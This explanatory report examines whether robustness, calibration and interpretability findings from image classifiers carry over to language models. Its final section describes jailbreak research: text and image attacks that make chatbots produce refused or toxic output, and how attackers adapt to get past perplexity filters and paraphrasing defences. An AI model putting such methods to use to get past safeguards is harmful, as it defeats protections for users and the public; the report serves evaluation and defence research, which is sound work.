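# When safety findings from vision models carry over to language models

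## The vision findings and how they are retested on language models

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. Much of what researchers believe about how neural networks fail comes from experiments on image classifiers in the decade after 2013. Those experiments tested how easily an attacker can fool a network, how well its accuracy holds up on unfamiliar data, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether anyone can find out what it relied on. People now talk to language models and increasingly hand work to them, and it is not obvious that the findings from image classifiers apply to these systems.

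People often reason as though safety findings from vision models carry over to language models. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, did so in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He warned them that his own field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years on attacks against image classifiers and had made very limited progress. He feared that the same would happen with language models, "but worse". This is an argument by analogy, and the way to check it is to repeat the vision experiment on language models, which this report calls a *retest*.

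### Two kinds of network

Image classifiers and language models both pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. In a network that processes images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The numbers that encode an input at a given layer are its representation.

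An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for the brightness of its colours, and outputs a probability for every label on a list that the developers fixed before training. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of thumbnail-sized photographs, has ten labels, and ImageNet has a thousand. For most of the 2010s, the usual architecture was the convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image. The vision transformer, a later alternative adapted from language models, cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (an embedding) and combines information from all the patches through a mechanism called attention.

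Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into an embedding and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a narrow sense, a language model is therefore also a classifier whose labels are tokens. But users want answers, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

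For attacks, the difference in input matters a great deal. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Take a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small budget ε. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

and the model misclassifies x′. For images, D is commonly the largest change to any single pixel, and a common budget is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, which a person hardly notices. Since pixel values vary almost continuously, an attacker can calculate how the model's error responds to each pixel, nudge every pixel in the harmful direction, and repeat.

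An attacker can't change text by tiny amounts, as they can an image, because text is made of discrete tokens. With access to the model's internals, they can shift the embedding of "cat" slightly, but the result generally corresponds to no token, so nobody could type it. An attacker who can only edit the text has to swap, insert or delete whole tokens, and a single swap can change the correct label, as when "the film was good" becomes "the film was bad".

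Training also differs. Developers train an image classifier on pictures that people have labelled, sometimes starting from random weights and sometimes after *pretraining* on a larger collection of pictures. A modern language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in text containing trillions of tokens. The correct answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind of response more likely. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.

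Many of the older retests used BERT rather than a base model or an assistant. BERT is a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in gaps in text, and researchers then fine-tuned it to sort sentences into a handful of classes. A fine-tuned BERT has a fixed list of labels, like an image classifier, so its results are easier to compare with those from vision but less informative about chatbots.

### Nine findings and four verdicts

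Researchers first established each of the following on vision models. On language models each is a claim to test.

- Small perturbations fool classifiers. A change too slight for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong label.
- Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs so as to withstand them, costs accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- Attacks transfer: an adversarial example built against one model often fools another that the attacker has never had access to.
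- Larger models are more robust than smaller ones.
- Under distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use), accuracy tracks ordinary accuracy. The model that scores better on the familiar test tends to score better on the new data too.
- Networks exploit spurious correlations, cues that predict the label in the training data without being what defines it. A classifier may label a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it.
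- Modern networks are overconfident. They assign their answers higher probabilities than their record of being right would justify, which is a failure of calibration.
- Importance scores, which state how much each pixel contributed to an output, can mislead. A convincing heat map may have little to do with what the network computed.
- Some neurons stand for recognisable concepts, in that a single unit responds strongly to, say, wheels or dogs' faces and weakly to most other things.

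A finding has *carried over* when language models give the same result, and *reversed* when they give the opposite one. It is *conditional* when the same result appears only under specific conditions, such as in base models but not in post-trained ones. Some pairs of experiments are *not comparable* because their measures are too different. For example, the size of a change of eight brightness steps per pixel can't be compared with that of swapping three words per sentence.

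### Why a retest is hard to read

A convolutional network trained on photographs differs from a chatbot in input type, architecture, size, training data and training objective, and researchers usually evaluate the two with different metrics. Any of these six differences may explain why results differ between the models, and two of them may cancel out when the results agree.

Vision researchers ran into this problem in work on images alone. Around 2021, several studies concluded that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that these comparisons were unfair because they typically matched ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, against a transformer with about 86 million, and the training data and methods also differed. Bai and colleagues instead compared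 two networks of similar size and ordinary accuracy. After adversarial training, the transformer still led, classifying 40.3% of attacked images correctly against 32.3% for the convolutional network. But when they replaced one component of ResNet-50, the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), with the version transformers use, its accuracy on attacked images also reached 40.3%.

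The transformer kept its lead on shifted images after the matching, and Bai and colleagues credited its attention-based design. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) soon contradicted that conclusion too. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, they found that newer convolutional networks could equal transformers and sometimes beat them, with no clear winner overall. Such findings conflict partly because a typical study compares few models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested a large collection of image classifiers and contradicted several earlier results, but it reproduced most of those when it used only pools of models like the original ones.

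All of this involved one type of input and one set of labels. A retest on text changes both, and often requires a new way to calculate the metric. An image classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. A chatbot asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one of those strings is not the model's confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each to a short form, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Calibration can then be measured as it is for a classifier, but the result can also depend on how the answers are sampled and grouped.

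### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether text models lose less accuracy than image models when the data shift. An old paper on an image classifier, trained from random weights, reports a loss of 30 percentage points. The researcher tests a modern pretrained text model and finds a loss of 13 points, so text models appear to lose 17 points less.

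Now fill in the two missing experiments.

| Points of accuracy lost under shift (invented) | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | 30 | 31 |
| Pretrained | 12 | 13 |

In each row of the table, the text model does one point worse than the vision model. In each column, pretraining saves 18 points. The 17-point advantage that the researcher credited to text is the 18 points saved by pretraining minus the one point lost by using text. The original comparison was between diagonal cells of the table, which differ in both modality and pretraining, so it could not separate the two effects.

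The effect of modality can also depend on pretraining, in which case it has no single value. If the pretrained image model in the invented example lost 25 points instead of 12, pretraining would reduce the drop by 5 points for images and 18 for text. The text model would then do one point worse than the image model without pretraining and 12 points better with it.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, ran something close to this grid for spurious correlations. They tested image networks and BERT at several sizes, each either pretrained or started from random weights. Larger pretrained models did better on the hardest subgroup of both a bird-photograph dataset and a sentence-pair dataset, while larger models without pretraining did no worse than smaller ones. Even in this comparison, the image and language models differ in more than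 their input. The image networks are convolutional and their pretraining used labelled photographs, while BERT is a transformer and its pretraining used raw text.

### Designs that isolate one cause

The cleanest test of pretraining keeps the network and the task fixed and changes only the starting weights. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) did this for images. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, pretraining raised accuracy on attacked images from 45.8% to 57.4% and left accuracy on ordinary images at about 87%. So if a retest compares an image network without pretraining to a pretrained text model, pretraining could explain part of any difference in robustness.

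Studies of pretraining on text have often changed the architecture at the same time. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared models such as BERT with older designs and found the pretrained transformers more robust under distribution shift. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) made a similar comparison on noisy data and found them less robust. Neither comparison separates the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer architecture. The 2020 study does show that the quantity of text cannot explain BERT's advantage, because some of its older models used GloVe word embeddings, which were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

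The effect of size is easier to isolate because the Pythia language models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) used all eight.

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it measures more than the effect of post-training, because researchers normally question the assistant through a chat template, the fixed format that marks which words are the user's and which are the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, therefore tested six models in three versions each: the base model, the post-trained model without the template, and the post-trained model with it. Post-training caused most of the damage to calibration, and the template added some more.

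The form of the input is harder to vary alone. Researchers can train a transformer on image patches or text tokens, but the content then changes along with the form. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made images more like text by replacing each patch with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 1,024 "visual words". They kept the images, labels and training settings the same. In one of their larger networks, accuracy on sketches rose from 28.6% to 39.1% while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, though errors on corrupted photographs rose slightly. The method doesn't completely isolate the form of the input, because the codebook comes from a separately trained network.

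*Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) instead rendered text as images. Its model withstood most spelling-level attacks better than BERT. However, such tests can rest on unrealistic assumptions. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) tested a later pixel-based model on misspelled sentences, assuming that they split into the same tokens as the clean ones, which in practice they usually do not.

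A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, allows the most direct comparison of attacks through the two kinds of input. The attacker tries to get the same result, such as a forbidden answer, first through the picture and then through the prompt. The language model, its post-training and the test of success all stay the same. The input and its route to the language model differ. Text goes in directly, while a picture first passes through a vision encoder and a module that converts the encoder's output into embeddings.

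That route lowers performance even without an attack. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) gave models the same mathematics problems as text and as images of the text, and every model did worse on the images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes the same gap in coding and knowledge tasks. Length is one possible cause, since an image takes up many more tokens than the words it replaces. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaced words in a question with images, tested this by restoring the words and adding blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score, whereas it fell 13.5 points when a single image replaced words, so length alone is not the cause.

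The vision encoder is a more serious complication. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) kept the language model fixed and changed only the encoder. Attacks built on a system with an ordinary encoder almost never worked on systems whose encoders had been hardened against attack, but attacks built on one hardened system worked more often on other hardened systems. A successful attack through an image may therefore expose a weakness in the encoder, which is itself a vision model, without showing how the language model compares.

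## Four explanations of why a finding carries over or fails

Few researchers defend a general theory of when results from vision models apply to language models. Most explain a single case, such as why one attack fails on text or why one assistant is overconfident. The four views below combine such explanations, so each is broader than most of the people quoted have claimed. All four can be true at once.

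### A shared learning process

The first explanation is that gradient descent produces similar weaknesses and internal structures whatever data a network learns from. Nearly all modern networks are trained with this method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each chosen to lower the error.

Carlini's version concerns weaknesses. The usual attack on an image model uses the same procedure as training, but it changes the input instead of the weights and tries to raise the error. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In his example, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After an imperceptible change to the photograph, it chose guacamole with 99% confidence. He said nobody needs to fear that particular mistake, but it was "pointing to something fundamental for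 all machine learning models".

Much of his warning, though, is about researchers. He showed a defence, published at a leading security conference, whose accuracy appeared to rise under attack. When he changed one character in the attack code, accuracy fell to 5%. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues make the same complaint about the whole field in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Later tests broke most of the past decade's defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out, and they think work on language models "risks repeating past patterns". Those patterns could recur even if vision and language models had nothing in common. Bad testing habits would explain why announced defences keep failing, but not why the networks are fragile.

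Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the version about internal structure in *Zoom In*. Their universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is something the network detects, such as a curve, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors in several convolutional networks with different designs. They had also found detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, which often mark the edge of an object. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects.

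They called this evidence "anecdotal", and all of it came from vision models. They also allowed for the possibility that "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch". There is some support for the hypothesis within language models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms models use for a task, and the types of component that implement them, tend to recur across model sizes. It is harder to check whether the structures match those in vision models. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, attributes this to superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons that also serve other features. Its author expects researchers to find many similar structures in language models once they can see past the superposition.

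### Do vision and language networks represent the world alike?

A more direct test of the first view is to compare the representations of vision and language models. If gradient descent finds the same structure in any data, and a vision model represents dogs as close to wolves, a language model should represent the word "dog" as close to "wolf".

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared fourteen vision models with fourteen language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's representations of many pictures to get a picture vector, and a language model's representations of the word in many Wikipedia sentences to get a word vector. Using 70% of the concepts, they calculated the rotation that best aligned the picture vectors with the word vectors. They then applied this rotation to the picture vectors of the remaining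 concepts. With the best pairs of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, for about 64% of these concepts. Random retrieval and two other baselines stayed below 1%. Larger language models did better than smaller ones in the same family.

This is far above chance, and Li and colleagues tested on concepts outside the thousand categories used to train the vision models. But the criterion is loose. They say the 100 nearest words correspond roughly to a coarse class of meanings, and when only the ten nearest words counted, the success rate was at most about one in five. Computing the rotation also requires matched examples.

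The ranking of the vision models raises a further doubt. Those that learned without labels, by filling in hidden patches of images, matched language models worst, though Li and colleagues argue that, at least for such models, "the only common source of bias is the world". The best matches were convolutional networks trained on labels that people had written, so human categories had shaped both these networks and the language models.

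Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data or objective. They gave three reasons. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also showed mathematically how convergence could come about in an idealised world. Define the association between two events a and b as

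PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which is high when they occur together more often than chance. Certain networks that learn to recognise which observations occur together end up with representations whose similarity equals this quantity, up to a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the probabilities are the same for pictures and for sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities. Real data break the assumption. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

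Their experiment needed no rotation. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, found the k = 10 nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of each caption in a language model, and measured the overlap:

score = average over all pairs of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Better language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

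*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across types of data but rejects the Platonic reading that they converge on the events in the world, because those events are not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what representations would be converging on.

The more damaging criticism is statistical. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which bigger models can look more alike without being so. When representations are long lists of numbers and the sample is small, some common measures give a positive score even to unrelated data. And researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a lucky one. The remedy is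 to shuffle the captions many times, repeat the whole procedure including the choice of the best layers, and find the threshold τ that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes

calibrated score = max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

so that, to take invented numbers, a raw 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, one widely used global measure, which compares the similarities among all items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with language ability. Calibration lowered this to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close.

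In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned nearest-neighbour comparisons as well. In a collection of 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a captioned picture of a car because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement within pairs of vision models and pairs of language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62 after the enlargement, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items.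 Ten neighbours were also about 1% of the original collection, which suggests that the original experiment measured agreement on broad categories.

They also repeated the original small experiment with newer language models. Alignment with vision had levelled off when measured against reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but the old trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-token prediction.

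*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, disputes the idea that only local structure is shared. It compares models' representations using minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items. After calibration, models with more capacity agreed more on which items were linked, both within neighbourhoods and across the whole collection. When the measure also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement dropped and the trend with capacity flattened.

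Of these studies, Koepke and colleagues' is the most informative about vision and language because it has a control within each type of input. Li and colleagues' 64% is the most striking number, but it rests on the loosest criterion. The evidence supports the view that vision and language models share broad categories, but gives little reason to expect that they share fine detail. It bears more directly on interpretability than on attacks, because two networks could share a weakness without having similar representations. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match.

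### The form of the input

On the second view, findings fail to carry over because text is a different kind of input. Discrete tokens make automated attacks less efficient, but attackers also have far more freedom. Vision researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image, because a large change can also change the right answer. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, for example, is not an attack on a classifier. That limit has no equivalent for a chatbot, which should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, "There are no meaningful bounds on adversaries."

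Carlini, one of Rando's co-authors, accepts part of the case for optimism. Asked after his talk whether text would be easier to defend, he compared an image, with perhaps a million continuous dimensions, to a prompt of perhaps a thousand words drawn from a hundred thousand possible tokens. He said the smaller space "might make things a lot easier", but he worried that nobody would be able to tell if it did. He could judge a defence for image classifiers in two days, and he knew of no one who could do that for a language model.

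The view also applies outside attacks, because images and text carry different information. Koepke and colleagues point out that pictures contain spatial detail that captions mostly leave out, while text can express negation and abstraction. But missing information can't fully explain the mismatch they found, because longer captions brought vision and language models closer only up to about 100 to 250 words, and a large gap remained.

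### The training regime

The third explanation is that differences in training matter more than the difference between pixels and tokens. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found that pretraining made image networks more robust, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training caused most of the decline in calibration.

The representation studies provide some clean evidence for this explanation. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did. It aligned less well after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, which changed the training but not the type of input.

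*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) reports a similar division among vision models. Twelve models trained to tell images or their contents apart shared much of their main structure, while two trained to reconstruct hidden patches did not. Radwan calls the shared structure "a description of what training paradigm a model came from". Two models are weak evidence for a general claim about reconstruction, although Li and colleagues' ranking also supports it.

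The strong form of the third view fits the evidence on representations poorly. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, and CLIP's vision model, trained with captions, were one of the pairs that kept their agreement in the enlarged collection. Although their training had little in common, they agreed far better with each other than DINOv2 did with a language model. Post-training doesn't explain the levelling-off in newer models either, since Koepke and colleagues saw it in base models alone. The view may still be right about calibration or robustness, where the comparisons described so far favour it.

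### The method of measurement

The fourth view is that some differences between vision and language come from how success is measured. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the answer is harmful, and somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, and Rando and colleagues note that many set-ups count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a model can score badly even when nobody has broken a safeguard.

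Interpretability also lacks agreed definitions. Olah and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." Two groups may call a neuron interpretable based on quite different tests.

Gröger and colleagues' result is a good example of the fourth view. They kept the models and data fixed, changed the scoring, and saw most of a published trend disappear. The view needs evidence like this, where scoring the same models in two ways leads to different conclusions, because otherwise one can always blame the scoring for an unwelcome result.

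### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different verdicts. If the shared learning process matters most, findings should carry over. If the form of the input matters most, they should fail or reverse, mainly where someone edits the input. If the training regime matters most, results should be conditional. If measurement matters most, results should not be comparable or should change with the metric. The table applies the strong form of each view to the nine findings from vision. These predictions are inferences from the views, and the views' proponents did not make most of them.

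| Question | Shared learning process | Form of the input | Training regime | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are attacks harder to find, and defences stronger, on text? | No, both kinds of network stay easy to fool | Automated attacks are harder to find, but attackers have more options | Depends on which attacks training covered | Depends on who judges harm |
| Does adversarial training cost ordinary accuracy? | Yes, in both | The cost differs, because word swaps and pixel changes differ | Pretraining reduces the cost | Depends on which ordinary tasks count |
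| Do attacks transfer between models? | Yes, in both | Less often on text, where models may split words differently | Mostly between models with similar training | Depends on what counts as success |
| Do larger models resist attacks better? | Yes, in both | Depends on the kind of edit | Only with suitable training | Depends on whether the attacker's effort is held fixed |
| Does familiar performance predict new performance? | Yes, in both | Less well on text, where a small edit can change the meaning | Yes among models with similar pretraining | Depends on what is new to a model trained on web text |
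| Do models exploit spurious correlations? | Yes, and the same remedies work | Yes, but the cues and remedies differ | Less after broad pretraining | Depends on how researchers divide the data into groups |
| Are models overconfident? | Yes, in both | Differs where one answer has many wordings | Depends on post-training | Depends on whose probability counts: a token's or an answer's |
| Do importance scores mislead? | Yes, in both | Differs, because removing a word is unlike hiding a pixel | Varies with how the model was trained | Depends on the test of a good explanation |
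| Do neurons stand for concepts? | Yes, often the same ones | Less often in text, which covers more abstract concepts | Depends on the training objective | Depends on the definition of "interpretable" |

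## Are attacks harder to find, and defences stronger, when the input is text?

Attacking an image classifier is an easy optimisation problem because the attacker can use the same kind of calculations as training. Training calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. An attacker instead calculates the gradient for each pixel, which takes roughly as much computation as one training step.

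Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack. For an image x with correct label y, and a network with weights θ and loss L, they add the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. No pixel value therefore changes by more than the budget ε, a condition usually written ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

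Such small steps add up because an image has so many pixels. A single linear unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, the attack, which moves each value by ε, changes the sum by εmn. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 values, so an attack with ε = 0.007 changes the sum by about 1,050m. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough for the attack to work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single step with ε = 0.25 left the digits easy for people to read but made one network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

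Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this single step as a rough attempt at a more general problem, which is to find the worst change within the budget:

maximise L(θ, x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Taking several smaller steps gives a stronger attack, but computing the true maximum is usually infeasible for a large network. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail simply because the search was poor.

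### What changes with text

A *threat model* is the set of assumptions security researchers make about an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For images, the formula above gives most of these assumptions. The attacker wants a wrong label, can change each pixel by up to ε, and in the strictest tests knows every weight (a *white-box* attack). Very few of these assumptions hold when the target is a chatbot.

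Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing one token with another. An algorithm has to try replacements and measure what happens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

There is also no natural limit on how much an attacker can change the text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that people don't normally inspect the prompts a model receives, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. The only hard limit is the model's context length, which is too large to matter. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

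The goal is the third difficulty. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, write the attacker's condition for success as

judge(answer, request) = 1

where the judge returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. A score that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow, so an algorithm has to optimise some stand-in for harm. A perfect judge doesn't exist either. Boreiko and colleagues observe that building one would amount to solving the jailbreak problem, presumably because a developer could then block every answer it flagged.

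### Robust models or weak attacks?

In 2023, chatbots looked robust to text attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. Each attack could set 30 tokens, and the better one produced toxic output in at most 8% of cases.

To find out whether the attacks had failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce an unlikely token, then checked whether the attacks could find any prompt with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of these problems, and only 30.6% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. Since the attacks failed on most problems known to be solvable, their failures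 on Vicuna are very weak evidence that it is robust.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked three vision-language models, two of them built on Vicuna, by altering the input image. The attacks produced the chosen toxic text every time and needed only small changes to the image. This is close to the direct comparison of input types described earlier, and the image attacks did much better than the text attacks. But a picture reaches the language model as embeddings that need not match any token. The experiment therefore shows that some embeddings make the model misbehave, but not that typed text could have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might achieve it.

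### Three vision defences tried on text

Zou and colleagues published a stronger text attack the same year. Jain and colleagues used it to test one defence from each of the three main families in vision: detecting attacks, cleaning the input before it reaches the model (preprocessing), and adversarial training. In vision, attackers had beaten the detectors for image classifiers, even when they didn't know the detector's weights, and had got round most preprocessing by adjusting their optimisation.

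Their detector used *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary sentences score low. The strings that attack algorithms produced looked like gibberish and scored very high. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any request in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, then blocked every prompt above it.

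The filter stopped every machine-made attack string on four of five chatbots and let through about 1% on the fifth. A second version, which checked the text in chunks of ten tokens, stopped them all. But averaged over the five models, the basic filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of normal prompts, and the second version 8.9%. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to reject so many legitimate requests, and suggested passing flagged prompts to a further defence.

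Jain and colleagues got a more surprising result when they let the attacker know about the perplexity filter. In vision, an attacker adds evading the detector to the objective, and the optimiser usually manages both tasks. On text, the optimiser could not manage both, and as the researchers gave low perplexity more weight, the attack soon worked no better than asking the harmful question plainly.

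The preprocessing defence used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. This resembles an older image defence that used a generative model to redraw the picture. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Target model | Attack | Attack, then paraphrase | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

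Paraphrasing undid nearly all of the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with almost everything even without the attack, so there was little for the defence to restore. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10% to 15%. With full access to a different paraphrasing model, Jain and colleagues got it to reproduce an attack string exactly, so an attacker with the same access could probably get past the defence.

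Jain and colleagues also tried a gentler kind of preprocessing, which split tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 6% to 11%. They inferred that safety training had taught the models to refuse requests only when the text was split in the usual way. The last of the three defences, a rough form of adversarial training, made almost no difference to the attack.

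Much of the difference between text and images lies in how much computing an attack needs. Jain and colleagues estimated that a text attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computing as an image attack. The attack they tested used 513,000 model evaluations, whereas an image attack can succeed after one gradient calculation. They asked whether the defences were really stronger on text or the optimisers were merely weak, and wrote that the weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." Later work has mostly found that the optimisers were weak.

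### A limit for text attacks

Boreiko and colleagues returned to the perplexity filter with better attacks, and argue that the earlier weak ones had created "a false sense of security". They also wanted a text equivalent of the pixel budget, so that researchers could compare attacks under the same rules. Their version counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and estimates the probability that token b follows token a as

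P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

where C is the number of occurrences (with a small correction for pairs that never occur). An attack is within the rules only if its perplexity under these probabilities stays below a threshold in every stretch of eight tokens. Since the measure is a table of counts, it is the same whichever model is under attack. It also has no neural network for an attacker to fool.

Averaged over ten open models, the strongest attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested succeeded 89% of the time without the limit and 82% when adapted to obey it. The attack that Jain and colleagues had used averaged 28% without the limit and 24% with it. The kind of filter that had seemed so effective in 2023 therefore lowered the best attack's success rate by only seven points. Part of the difference may lie in how strict the filters were. Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to let through 99.9%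 of ordinary text. A filter as strict as the earlier one would presumably stop more attacks but also turn away many more users.

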